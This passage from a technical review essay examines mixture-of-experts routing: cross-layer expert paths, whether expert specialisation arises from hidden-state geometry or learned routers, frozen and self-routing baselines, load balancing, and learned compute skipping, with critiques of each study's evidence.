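One choice among 32 experts gives at most 5 bits of information about a token, which is too little to identify a narrow category. Choices in several layers can identify one if the routers read different directions. In the two-dimensional example, if the next router has experts C and D with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the hidden states don't change in between, its choice depends on the difference between the two coordinates, which the earlier router could not read.

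| Hidden state | Earlier layer | Later layer | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | C | [A, C] |
| (1, 3) | A | D | [A, D] |
| (−1, −3) | B | C | [B, C] |
| (−3, −1) | B | D | [B, D] |

Each path handles only one kind of token, although every expert handles two. If both routers read the same direction, the later choice would repeat the earlier one and tokens would follow only two paths. In a language model, one layer might separate punctuation from words and another might separate code from prose. Together, the two choices would pick out punctuation in code, which neither would do alone.

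To check whether real routers behave this way, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's top expert from each part of its hidden state. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the hidden state | Expert in the current layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the current router | 99% | 35% |
| Invisible to the current router | 67% | 65–75% |

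The 99% figure mainly confirms the algebra. Ye and colleagues interpret the other figures as evidence of a hand-off, in which the visible part becomes nearly irrelevant after use and each expert turns the blind part into the next router's signal. But 35% is far above the 1% to 3% expected from random guessing among 32 to 128 equally used experts, so the visible part is still relevant. And the blind part predicts the current expert, which it can't influence, about as well as it predicts the next one. The blind part contains nearly all the dimensions of the hidden state, so it probably contains most of the token's properties, including many that correlate with the routing without causing it.

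They also compared each part with its counterpart in the next layer. The blind parts were very similar (cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.90), and the visible parts were much less so. Most of this contrast could come from the projections. If two neighbouring routers read unrelated sets of 64 directions out of 2,048, the visible parts of even an unchanged hidden state would have a similarity of only about 0.03, and the blind parts about 0.97. The low similarity is therefore good evidence that neighbouring routers read different directions, which is enough for the argument about combining choices, but poor evidence that the model rewrites the information they read.

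*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that experts influence later routing. The hidden state is a running sum, so Li and colleagues could divide each router score into contributions from the original token, the attention blocks and the earlier MoE layers. They measured a component's influence by how much its contributions varied between experts, since adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the routing. In all four models they studied, earlier MoE layers usually had more influence than attention, except in the first few layers.

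This fits the idea that experts help determine later routing decisions, but their influence often extends well beyond the next layer. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues removed one early expert's contribution from the router scores. This changed how the top experts ranked 4, 9 and 14 layers later, far more than removing any other expert from the same layer did.

### Paths that cross languages

Ye and colleagues then looked at what tokens on the same path have in common. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths.

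One path carries "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Another carries "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third carries "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of Lenovo. These examples are good evidence that the groupings are learned, because an untrained network would send an English word and its Chinese translation down the same path only by chance.

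Ye and colleagues say the examples are representative of thousands of similar groups, but they don't give the share of tokens in such groups. That share could be small, since even 5,000 coherent groups of 100 tokens each would cover only 5% of the data.

They also followed a single token, the colon, through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Language models generated the test sentences, which used the colon to declare a type in code, introduce a list or separate hours from minutes. In a plot of 500 paths, the three uses form visibly different bundles. The experts have the same positions in all three panels, so the layout does not cause the difference.

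This contradicts the simplest version of Xue and colleagues' conclusion, that a token's identity determines its route. It is less clear that the routes depend on the colon's function, because the three kinds of colon also have very different surroundings (program code, ordinary sentences and digits), and attention brings information about those surroundings into the colon's hidden state. A stricter test would compare colons with different functions in similar surroundings, such as a type declaration and a dictionary entry in the same program. The plot also doesn't show whether the whole path separates the three uses better than the best single layer does.

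Routing in a single layer can reflect more than token identity. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tends to send words that express doubt about its current approach, such as "wait" and "probably", to a small set of experts.

Ye and colleagues go further and argue that routing bypasses surface features altogether. In all six models, their probes found most of the information about language, token identity and position in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This is partly to be expected, because the blind part has 94% to 99% of the dimensions. Comparing the visible part with random subspaces of the same size would show whether routers really avoid these features. Nuriyev and Kulp, however, recovered tokens from expert selections. The two results can both be true, because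 weak traces of a token's identity can add up over many layers, and Ye and colleagues find stronger traces in the earliest and last layers.

### Whether paths are purer than experts

Ye and colleagues used artificial paths for their main quantitative test. At each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters by the similarity of their visible parts, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. They did the same with the blind parts and with the whole hidden states. They sampled 100 groups of each type, discarded those that an automated screen rated uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

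| Basis of the clusters | Groups that passed the screen | Distinct tokens in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The abstract describes the visible part's clusters as "substantially more monosemantic" than those of the whole state. The screen doesn't support this, since nearly all clusters of every type passed it, and a cluster made up of one word in one sense is already fully monosemantic. The clusters differ in how varied their words are, which still matters because a cluster of different words with a shared meaning is harder to explain by word identity. But the count may overstate the variety, since tokenizers usually treat "Exhibition" and "exhibition" as different tokens.

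The test also doesn't show that the router's directions are special. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest in the dimensions where the hidden state has its largest values. Using only the top 2% of dimensions by size, a probe predicted the top expert with roughly 30% to 80% accuracy, compared with a few per cent for random dimensions. Clusters built without the router, using only the 32 largest dimensions, might be just as varied.

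A more basic problem is that adding a layer to a path can split a group of tokens but never merge two groups. Longer paths therefore produce smaller groups, which look purer even if the routing is meaningless. Suppose there are a million tokens of ten equally common kinds, and each goes to one of 32 experts at random in every layer. The last column gives the average share of tokens that belong to the most common kind on their path.

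| Layers in the path | Tokens per possible path | Apparent purity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,250 | 10% |
| 2 | 977 | 12% |
| 3 | 31 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 99% |

Ye and colleagues don't control for this. They don't report the sizes of their groups, how coherence changes with path length, or how coherent groups of the same sizes would be with the paths shuffled among the tokens.

Random groups of several tokens would mostly be unrelated, so chance can't explain why "overseas" shares a path with its Chinese translations. It remains uncertain whether paths are easier to interpret than single experts. On average, each expert in gpt-oss-20b is the top choice for over 300,000 of the 10 million tokens, and a group that large will look more mixed than a group of 30, however the model routes its tokens. A fairer test would divide one expert's tokens into groups as small as those on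 the paths, using only their hidden states at that layer, and have raters judge both kinds of group without knowing which is which.

Looking at more than the top expert would also help. Each token in gpt-oss-20b goes to four of the 32 experts in a layer, which allows 35,960 combinations, slightly more than the 32,768 top-expert paths through three layers. Lasy and colleagues suggest these combinations as another possible unit of interpretation. If they turned out to be as coherent as paths, part of the reason single experts look so mixed would be that researchers have recorded only one of the four experts each token uses.

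## Is the specialisation learned, or does it follow from the geometry of the inputs?

Some of the structure in token paths exists before training. In an untrained DNA, path frequencies already follow a power law, and paths already group near-identical patches. Training changes the groups, for example by putting "overseas" on the same path as its Chinese translation. This could be because the router learns to recognise a useful category of tokens, or because the rest of the network learns to give related tokens similar hidden states, which almost any router would keep together.

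In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that specialisation is a property of the hidden states, not of the router. If they are right, calling an expert a specialist in speech verbs is just another way of saying that speech verbs have similar hidden states.

### Why any linear router keeps similar tokens together

The argument starts from the router's formula. If two tokens have hidden states x and x′, their expert scores differ by Wx − Wx′, which equals W(x − x′). A matrix can stretch a vector by at most some fixed factor, written ‖W‖, so

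‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

The closer two hidden states are, the closer their scores must be. This holds for every matrix W, including a random one.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the router chooses between two experts. The choice then depends on which side of a line through the origin the token's hidden state falls on. If the router's weights are random, the line's direction is random too, and the chance that it separates two tokens is the angle between their hidden states divided by 180°. The table uses invented hidden states. Its last column assumes ten independent random routers and hidden states that don't change between layers.

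| Pair of tokens | Angle | Chance that one random router separates them | Chance that they share a path through ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "said" (4, 1) and "explained" (4, 1.2) | 2.7° | 1.5% | 86% |
| "said" (4, 1) and "seven" (1, 4) | 62° | 34% | 1.5% |

A researcher who inspected these paths would find speech verbs on one and numbers on another, even though no router had learned anything. The example only works because "said" starts out close to "explained", and in a real model that closeness has to come from training.

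Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of the inequality. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions in which the hidden states vary most. Splitting x − x′ into the part along those directions and the remainder gives

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the last term is negligible when r is 1,200. The bound is still only slightly tighter than the simple inequality, because the trained router already responds mainly to the directions in which the data vary. The actual differences in score are also far below both bounds, so neither is much use for predicting how similar the scores of two particular tokens will be.

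It also limits only the scores, not the choice of experts. If a token's sixth and seventh highest scores are almost tied, a tiny change in its hidden state can change which of the two experts is chosen. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 main directions, most tokens still had the same top expert, but more than 40% got a different sixth expert. The geometric argument therefore applies better to paths of top experts than to complete ribbons.

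The inequality doesn't work in reverse. Tokens with very different hidden states can get similar scores, because the scores don't depend on most of the hidden state's dimensions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this when they compared pairs of tokens in five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with dissimilar hidden states. In their abstract, they call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their plots show that it isn't necessary.

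### Similar to the model, but not to a person

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same relation for whole texts. They averaged the hidden states in each of 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, and texts with more similar averages used more similar experts. A web text and a mathematical text tended to have less similar hidden states than two texts from the same source. This offers a simple explanation for the subject specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE, because texts on different subjects occupy different regions of the hidden space.

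The geometry of the inputs also explains why context matters more in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer's router sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a programming one. The overlap shrank in later layers, as attention added information about the surrounding words. Xue and colleagues found little effect of context in OpenMoE, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training.

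They then looked for cases where similarity inside the model differs from similarity as a person would judge it. They took solutions that 60 language models wrote for 30 competition maths problems, and recorded which experts in three MoE models handled 80% of each solution's tokens. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, and so did two solutions to different problems by the same model.

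So the experts seem to respond to a model's writing style at least as much as to the problem it is solving. That is surprising if we expect experts to follow subject matter, though a person can recognise and name a writing style too. The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance. If every expert handled the same number of tokens, 80% of the experts would handle 80% of the tokens, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%.

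In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon to almost the same experts while reading them. The routing diverged once the model began to write. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the overlap arises because the model begins its answers in much the same way, with phrases such as "We need to". Near the output, a hidden state may represent the text to come more than the text already read. They found no comparable overlap in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't write out its reasoning, which supports this explanation.

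If this explanation is right, researchers who label experts in late layers by their input tokens may be looking at the wrong property. An expert could have a clear speciality, such as starting an explanation, even if its input tokens look like a random mixture of words.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, which remains an open problem in dense models too. This doesn't quite follow, because a router reduces thousands of numbers to a choice among a few dozen experts, and a summary can be easier to understand than what it summarises. For example, one can explain why a thermostat switches on without knowing how every molecule in the room moves. The geometric argument shows that routes get their structure from hidden states, but whether that structure is easy to name remains an empirical question.

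### Experts that every subject uses

If texts on different subjects share some features, the geometric account predicts that they will also share some experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found such experts in three MoE models and call them a "standing committee". They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each layer, they identified the committee as follows:

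1. They averaged each expert's routing weight over the questions in a domain and ranked the experts.
2. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. With nine domains, that means at least eight.
3. Among these, they kept an expert only if no other had both a better average rank and a more consistent rank across domains.

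The table summarises their results for all layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which process every token and are not part of the committee.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Committee members per layer | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Committee's share of routing weight, median layer | 28% | 42% | 40% |
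| Highest share in any layer | 44.0% | 70.5% | 67.0% |
| Layers where the share exceeds half | 0 of 16 | 10 of 26 | 5 of 48 |

The abstract says that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers. The concentration is still striking, since three experts out of 64 would receive about 5% of the weight if all were used evenly.

However, Wang, Xu and colleagues normally read the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:", and the model is always about to name an option at that point. The hidden states there should be similar across subjects, so any linear router would tend to pick the same experts. Seeing the same experts at the last token therefore tells us little about which experts processed the question itself.

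They repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which don't share an exam format, and again found committees of one to four experts. Across the 14 layers with results for both datasets, only eight of the 28 web-text committee members also belong to the exam committee in the same layer. Chance would produce about one such overlap, so the two datasets do share some core experts. But the committees change too much with the kind of text to be independent of domain in any strong sense.

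Committee membership also depends on the number of experts used per token. When Wang, Xu and colleagues made OLMoE use six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained in the new committees.

The router consistently sent tokens such as "the", "in", "Which", "Suppose" and question marks to committee experts, while it spread technical terms over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that the committee handles reasoning and syntax. Syntax is the safer description, because these words are common in exam questions on every subject, and "Suppose" can go to the same expert without that expert doing any reasoning.

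Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight, mostly because the model often gave no answer. In one of these layers, the committee was a single expert. The researchers did not suppress other experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to committee members.

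These findings are compatible with the subject specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues saw in the same OLMoE model. Their sources, such as scientific papers and code, differed in form as well as subject, whereas all MMLU questions have the same form. Both results would make sense if form influenced routing more than subject did.

### Routers that never learn

A frozen random router provides a more direct test, because it can't learn any categories itself. If it works as well as a learned router, the hidden states must supply whatever information good routing needs. Three studies made the comparison and seem to disagree:

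| | Gu and colleagues | Mohamud and colleagues | Smithline and Mascioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers | 0.5 billion parameters, 12 layers | One layer |
| Task | Web text | Web text | Adding 7 to a number |
| Experts used per token | 4 of 16 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Measure | Perplexity | Perplexity | Accuracy without the experts |
| Learned router | 12.91 | 26.7 | 44.3% |
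| Frozen random router | 16.14 | 27.0 | 49.1% |

Unlike the other columns, the last one measures how much of the task attention can do alone. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained tiny transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, then switched off the MLP or the experts. Attention alone got 11.9% of digits right in a dense network and 44.3% in an MoE model with a learned router, so splitting the MLP into experts had shifted some of the computation into attention. Attention also reached 23.7% in a dense network whose MLP was as narrow as one expert, so part of the shift came from giving each token a smaller MLP.

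A frozen random router produced the shift just as well. With five runs per router and standard deviations of about 10 points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, every complete network solved the addition task perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the frozen router was as good as the learned one or that its experts specialised in the same way.

On a harder task, addition modulo 113, learning the routing did help. All five networks with learned routers solved it, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. Only four of the five with frozen routers did, and they typically needed about 27,500 passes.

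The other two studies are harder to reconcile, because both measure perplexity on ordinary text. Gu and colleagues found that a frozen router increased perplexity by 25%, while Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, found an increase of only 1%. The number of experts might explain the gap. A router that picks 4 experts from 16 has 1,820 possible combinations, while one that picks 2 from 8 has only 28, so a good choice could matter more in the larger model. Sparsity can't explain the gap, since both models use a quarter of their experts for each token.

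Load balancing is another possible cause. Gu and colleagues used a balancing loss when they trained the model with the frozen router. A frozen router can't adjust its weights to reduce that loss, so training would change the hidden states instead, which might make them worse for predicting text. Mohamud and colleagues switched the loss off in their comparison.

The two baselines may also be different kinds of router. Gu and colleagues describe theirs only as "frozen random routers", and the model using them trained 36% faster and used 29% less memory than the one with learned routers. Freezing the router matrices should save very little time or memory, since they contain only about 0.05% of the parameters, so something else probably differed too. Mohamud and colleagues also tested a router that drew new random scores every time, regardless of the token. This raised perplexity by 30%, to 34.6,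 which is closer to Gu and colleagues' result than the perplexity with Mohamud and colleagues' frozen router.

The difference between 27.0 and 34.6 shows that sending similar tokens to the same experts helps, and that a router can do this without learning. The random scores did slightly worse than a dense network, which reached 33.6, so the extra parameters in the experts were of no use without consistent routing.

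The frozen router also distributed tokens about as unevenly as the learned one. Averaged over the layers, the busiest expert received 44.9% of tokens with the frozen router and 45.3% with the learned one. This unevenness therefore doesn't require the router to learn to favour popular experts, although the hidden states could still adapt in ways that favour them.

### Reading the expert from the hidden state

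Mohamud and colleagues went further and removed the router. Their method, Self-Routing, uses some of the numbers in each token's hidden state directly as expert scores. With 768 numbers per token and eight experts, the last eight numbers are the scores, and the token goes to the two experts with the highest scores. If those eight numbers were 0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9, −1.1, 0.0 and 0.5, the token would go to experts 2 and 5.

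Self-Routing performed about as well as a learned router. Over three runs of each, its average validation loss was 2.712, compared with 2.711 for the learned router. It also worked with eight randomly chosen positions in each layer instead of the last eight.

The experts still showed recognisable patterns. Mohamud and colleagues assigned about 4.5 million tokens to their top experts and listed each expert's 20 most frequent tokens. The lists included groups of punctuation marks, numbers, function words and word pieces, similar to those other researchers have found with learned routers. So these patterns can arise without a separate, learned router.

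But training may have adapted the hidden states to routing. It can change a token's eight numbers to favour an expert that helped, just as it adjusts the weights of a learned router. Mohamud and colleagues believe this happened. When they plotted tokens by the eight routing numbers and coloured them by top expert, the colours formed clearer regions than in plots based on other numbers from the same hidden states.

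This evidence is weaker than it looks. The top expert is by definition the one with the largest of the eight routing numbers, so a plot of those numbers should separate the experts even in an untrained model. Comparing plots from before and after training would be more informative, as would checking whether a token's part of speech or meaning can be predicted better from the routing numbers than from the others.

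### Tasks with a known division of labour

Nobody knows which division of labour between modules would be correct for natural text. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* by using synthetic data. They generated each example by choosing a rule and applying it, so specialisation is perfect when the modules divide the examples by the rule that generated them.

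If we know the rules, we can distinguish collapse from poor specialisation. Suppose there are four equally common rules and four modules. If module 1 handles every example, routing has collapsed. If each module handles a quarter of the examples from every rule, the load is balanced and routing has not collapsed, but the modules have not specialised. In both cases, the choice of module gives no information about the rule, whereas it gives the full 2 bits if each module handles a different rule.

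Smithline and Mascioli measured this kind of information in their addition task, where each output digit requires one of three operations: adding 7 for the ones digit, and either adding a carried 1 or copying for each later digit. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the choice of expert is independent of the operation and 1 if each determines the other.

For MoE models with learned routers, the average was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five runs. For a variant with a different type of MLP, the average was 0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.20. In one run of that variant, one expert received 88% of the tokens that required adding 7, and another received 87% of those that required adding 1. In other runs, the operations were spread much more widely across experts. Smithline and Mascioli suspect that small differences early in training determine which expert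 handles which operation and how cleanly. On addition modulo 113, routing showed no relation to the structure of the input.

Some of the experts' specialisation had a causal effect on accuracy. Switching off the expert that received most of the "add 7" tokens lowered accuracy on those tokens by 31 points (38 in the variant), but lowered accuracy on "add 1" tokens by only 6 or 7 points.

Even here, part of the result has a simple geometric explanation. The network always adds 7 at the ones digit and only there, so a router could separate these tokens by their position, which is present in the hidden state from the start, without representing the operation. The separation between adding 1 and copying is better evidence of learned specialisation, because both occur at the same positions.

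Smithline and Mascioli also don't compare their scores with those of a frozen random router, which would show what the router learned. They use a chance level of 0.0008, which they obtained by simulating random assignments. A frozen random router would probably score higher than that, because its choices still depend on the hidden state. They trained models with such routers for their other tests, so they could calculate the score from those models.

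### What load balancing teaches a router to ignore

There is one respect in which a router clearly can depart from the geometry it receives. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that load balancing encourages it to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. They write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξ is the part that distinguishes each token and averages to zero over the batch. When the scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, so the ξ parts cancel out in the average. With N experts, the average probability of expert i is then approximately

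1/N + ((Wμ)ᵢ − average of Wμ over the experts) / N

This equals 1/N for every expert only if the shared part μ adds the same amount to every score, in which case it doesn't affect which experts are selected. The proof covers a simplified balancing loss without the main training objective, so in a real model we should expect the shared part to have less effect on routing, but still some.

The diversity of each batch affects what the tokens sent to the same expert have in common. Suppose half of the training text is code and half is prose, and a router sends all code to expert A and all prose to expert B. Over the whole mixture, each expert receives half of the tokens, and the balancing loss is at its minimum, α. In a small batch that contains only code, expert A receives every token and the loss is 2α. Training then pushes the router to send some code to B, although the overall load was already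 balanced.

This could explain a result that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite from Qiu and colleagues' *Demons in the Detail* (2025). Models that balanced the load within small batches lost their specialisation and used the same experts for different topics. Balancing over the global batch, which combines all the text in a training step, avoids this because topics can then use different experts without a penalty. Studies of specialisation may therefore disagree partly because the models' developers calculated the balancing loss differently.

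Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also looked for this effect in trained models. In gpt-oss-20b, which used a balancing loss, hidden states became more alike in later layers, and the router gave little weight to the direction they shared. They did not see this in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, which had no such loss. But the developers of both models also used a different optimiser, Muon, and the hidden states in Trinity Mini didn't become more alike with depth, so its router may have had less of a shared direction to suppress.

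### Whether the geometry is learned for routing

The strongest reply to the geometric account is that training shapes an MoE model's hidden states and its router together. Specialisation that comes from the hidden states is therefore still learned, and the routing may have partly shaped those states. In that case, geometry and learned routing would be two descriptions of the same process.

Existing results are consistent with this reply but don't confirm it. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the words of a text, routers became less confident because the hidden states lined up less well with the directions the routers read. So the two are better aligned on normal text, but either could have adapted to the other. The success of frozen routers is equally ambiguous, because hidden states may have adapted to the random weights, or they may contain so much information about each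 token that any fixed weights would produce useful groups.

To separate these possibilities, one could train four models on the same data, each adding one ingredient to the one before:

| Model | What the added ingredient tests |
|---|---|
| Dense model, with a random router that only records where each token would have gone | Starting point: geometry that arises without any routing |
| MoE model with a frozen random router, with no gradient passing from the routing weights to the hidden states | The effect of dividing the MLP into experts |
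| The same model with that gradient allowed | Hidden states adapting to the router |
| MoE model with a learned router | The router adapting to the hidden states |

The second model is necessary because, as Smithline and Mascioli found, dividing the MLP into experts can change what attention computes even if the router is never trained. In the dense model, the hidden states may share a large common component, which would make the random router send nearly all tokens to the same few experts. To correct for this, the experimenter would need to subtract the average hidden state before routing.

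Each model would then need the same test of specialisation, such as asking raters to predict which tokens take a route. If raters could predict the dense model's recorded routes as well as those of the fully trained MoE model, the strongest form of the geometric account would be right, and an MoE model's routes would reveal nothing that a random router couldn't reveal about a dense model. An improvement at the third model would show that hidden states learn to support routing, and one at the fourth would show what the router itself contributes. None of the studies above makes the full comparison. Mohamud and colleagues come closest by training versions of the last two models, but they compared perplexity and load, not how well a person can predict the routes.

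## Does learned compute allocation follow anything a person can name?

Routing can vary how many modules process a token as well as which ones, so some tokens can get more compute than others. Cowsik and colleagues say that their DNAs "learn to allocate compute and active parameters in an interpretable way". This claim is in one respect easier to test than claims about paths, because the compute spent on a token is a single number and we can judge a description by how well it predicts that number. The usual description is that difficult or important tokens get more compute.

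### How a network learns to skip

Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016 for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. His network could repeat its update on the same item. After each update, a small unit produced a number between 0 and 1, and the network moved on once these numbers added up to nearly 1. The training loss included a penalty for each repetition, so repeating an update lowered the loss only if it reduced the error by more than the penalty. The size of the penalty affected the total computation only indirectly.

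*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixes the total compute in advance. Each routed block of the transformer has a router that scores every token in a sequence. Only the k highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and the others keep their hidden states unchanged. In the best configuration, every second block was routed and processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence. Random scores made the model drastically worse, so it matters which tokens a block processes.

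In a preliminary analysis, the tokens that went through more blocks tended to be those where the model was less certain about its prediction. But Raposo and colleagues point out that routers must learn more than this, because later tokens can't attend to a token in a block it skipped. A router may therefore process a token in a block because later tokens depend on its information, even if the token's own prediction is easy.

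DNAs save compute through identity modules, which return a token's hidden state unchanged. In the update rule, such a module contributes ρ(h − h) = 0. To control how often routers use these modules, Cowsik and colleagues adapted the bias method that DeepSeek uses for load balancing. At each step, the router picks the k modules with the highest ρᵢ + bᵢ, where the bias bᵢ is zero for every module except the identity modules. After each training step, the bias changes according to

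b ← b + u · sign(r · k · T − n)

Here T is the number of tokens in the batch, r the share of visits that should be skips, n the number of visits to identity modules at that step, and u a small constant. (In place of T, the paper has the average token count across all modules. In the example below, that would make the target about 40 skips instead of 500, so T is probably what it means.)

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, k is 2 and r is 25%. The routers make 2,000 selections at each step, so the target is 500 skips. If only 380 selections went to identity modules, the sign is positive and the bias rises by u. With an invented u of 0.001, the bias might rise from 0.0195 to 0.0205. The table shows the effect on one token.

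| Module | Router's probability | Selection score before | Selection score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 4 | 0.30 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| Module 9 | 0.12 | 0.1200 | 0.1200 |
| Identity module | 0.10 | 0.1195 | 0.1205 |

Before the update, the token goes to modules 4 and 9. Afterwards, it goes to module 4 and the identity module, which halves its computation at that step. The bias keeps rising until the batch has more than 500 skips, then falls.

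The designers therefore choose the total saving and, because each step has its own bias and count, largely determine how that saving is divided between steps. The network learns which tokens skip. "High compute" is relative to the rest of the training data, since the bias would also push a network trained only on photographs of clear sky to skip a quarter of its visits.

Larger models also use learned routing to vary the compute per token. *MoE++* (2024) gave MoE layers extra experts that output zero, copy their input or replace it with a constant. In the large language model of the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), each token goes to 12 experts, some of which do no computation. A bias keeps the average number of working experts close to 8, but the number varies widely between tokens, and its standard deviation grew to 3 during training.

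### Busy images and plain ones

For images, Cowsik and colleagues studied the top-2 DNA trained to skip 25% of its module visits. A patch can make up to 22 routed visits, two at each of 11 steps. If 15 of them go to working modules, its normalised compute is 15/22, or 0.68. An image's compute is the average over its 196 patches.

Across the ImageNet validation set, compute per image follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The researchers who measured this think it reflects the dataset more than the model. Averaging over many patches also tends to produce a bell shape, so the shape alone is weak evidence about either the dataset or the model.

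They then displayed four random images from each of three groups: the top 1% by compute, the middle 2% and the bottom 1%. The high-compute images have a lot of texture and detail, while the low-compute images are visually simple and contain no clear object. Among single patches, textures and boundaries also get more compute than flat areas.

The researchers' explanation is that the network uses compute to separate objects from their surroundings, and almost everything in a busy image looks like a boundary. This fits their finding that paths roughly divide a photograph into object, background and outline.

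However, edge density, the share of a patch taken up by sharp changes in brightness, might predict compute just as well. Both explanations predict low compute for a patch of clear sky, which has neither edges nor an object boundary. They differ for a patch of gravel, which has many edges but lies inside a single surface. If gravel gets as much compute as the outline of a bird, edge density is the better explanation. The high compute on textures is weak evidence for edge density, but Cowsik and colleagues don't compare the two explanations.

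### Text that gets less

The language model in this test is the top-2 DNA trained to skip 30% of its visits. Nearly all documents get about the same compute, but a few percent get much less. Cowsik and colleagues found that these documents contain HTML code, long lists of web links, parts of bibliographies, or many characters from scripts the model had not learned, such as Arabic, Greek and Hebrew.

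They attribute the narrow peak to the complexity of text, which they think makes most documents need a similar amount of compute. Averaging could also explain it. A passage of several hundred tokens mixes common words, rare words and punctuation, so large differences between its tokens could mostly cancel out. In either case, compute per document hardly varies between ordinary documents, so we can learn little about them from it.

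The tail is more informative. Text in an unfamiliar script gets less compute than ordinary English, though it should get more if compute followed difficulty, meaning how badly the model predicts the text. Cowsik and colleagues describe the documents in the tail as noisy or uninformative, which makes sense if extra compute wouldn't improve the predictions. But these documents also have fewer ordinary English words and more symbols, and a tokenizer built mainly for English cuts foreign scripts into many short pieces. Counting these symbols and short pieces might identify the tail without any reference to information or noise.

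For single tokens, they report that the lowest compute usually goes to particular objects, concepts or symbols that don't play a crucial role in the text. This description is hard to test because it includes no criterion for a crucial role. A rater who already knew which tokens had low compute could probably find a reason to call most of them unimportant.

### What the saving cost

Cowsik and colleagues compared the skipping language model with a dense model that they made about 30% shallower, with 17 layers instead of 24.

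| | Dense, 17 layers | Top-2 DNA, 30% skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.772 | 2.784 |
| ARC-Easy | 58.0% | 52.5% |
| BoolQ | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| HellaSwag | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| PIQA | 65.9% | 64.2% |
| RACE | 30.1% | 28.1% |
| Wikitext perplexity (lower is better) | 38.0 | 52.6 |

The DNA did worse on every measure. The differences on PIQA and RACE are small compared with their standard errors, but those on ARC-Easy and LAMBADA are not.

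The two models use similar amounts of computation. The paper lists 412 million active parameters for the DNA, but this appears to be the count before skipping. With 30% of the 46 routed visits skipped, the average would be about 312 million, almost the same as the dense model's 313 million. The DNA did worse even though it has 596 million parameters in total, nearly twice as many as the dense model.

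Skipping also raised the DNA's loss by 0.110, from 2.674, while removing layers raised the dense model's by 0.052. The DNAs with and without skipping also differ by one backbone block and one routed step, so skipping may not account for the whole increase. If the routers had learned which tokens could do without computation, we would expect the DNA's loss to rise less than that of a dense model that makes the same cut for every token.

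The allocation may still be useful, since the DNA might have done even worse with random skipping. Raposo and colleagues tested random skipping in their model, but Cowsik and colleagues report no such test for theirs. On images, the network that skips 25% came within a point of the dense network's accuracy, but it wasn't compared with a shallower dense network.

### Module reuse

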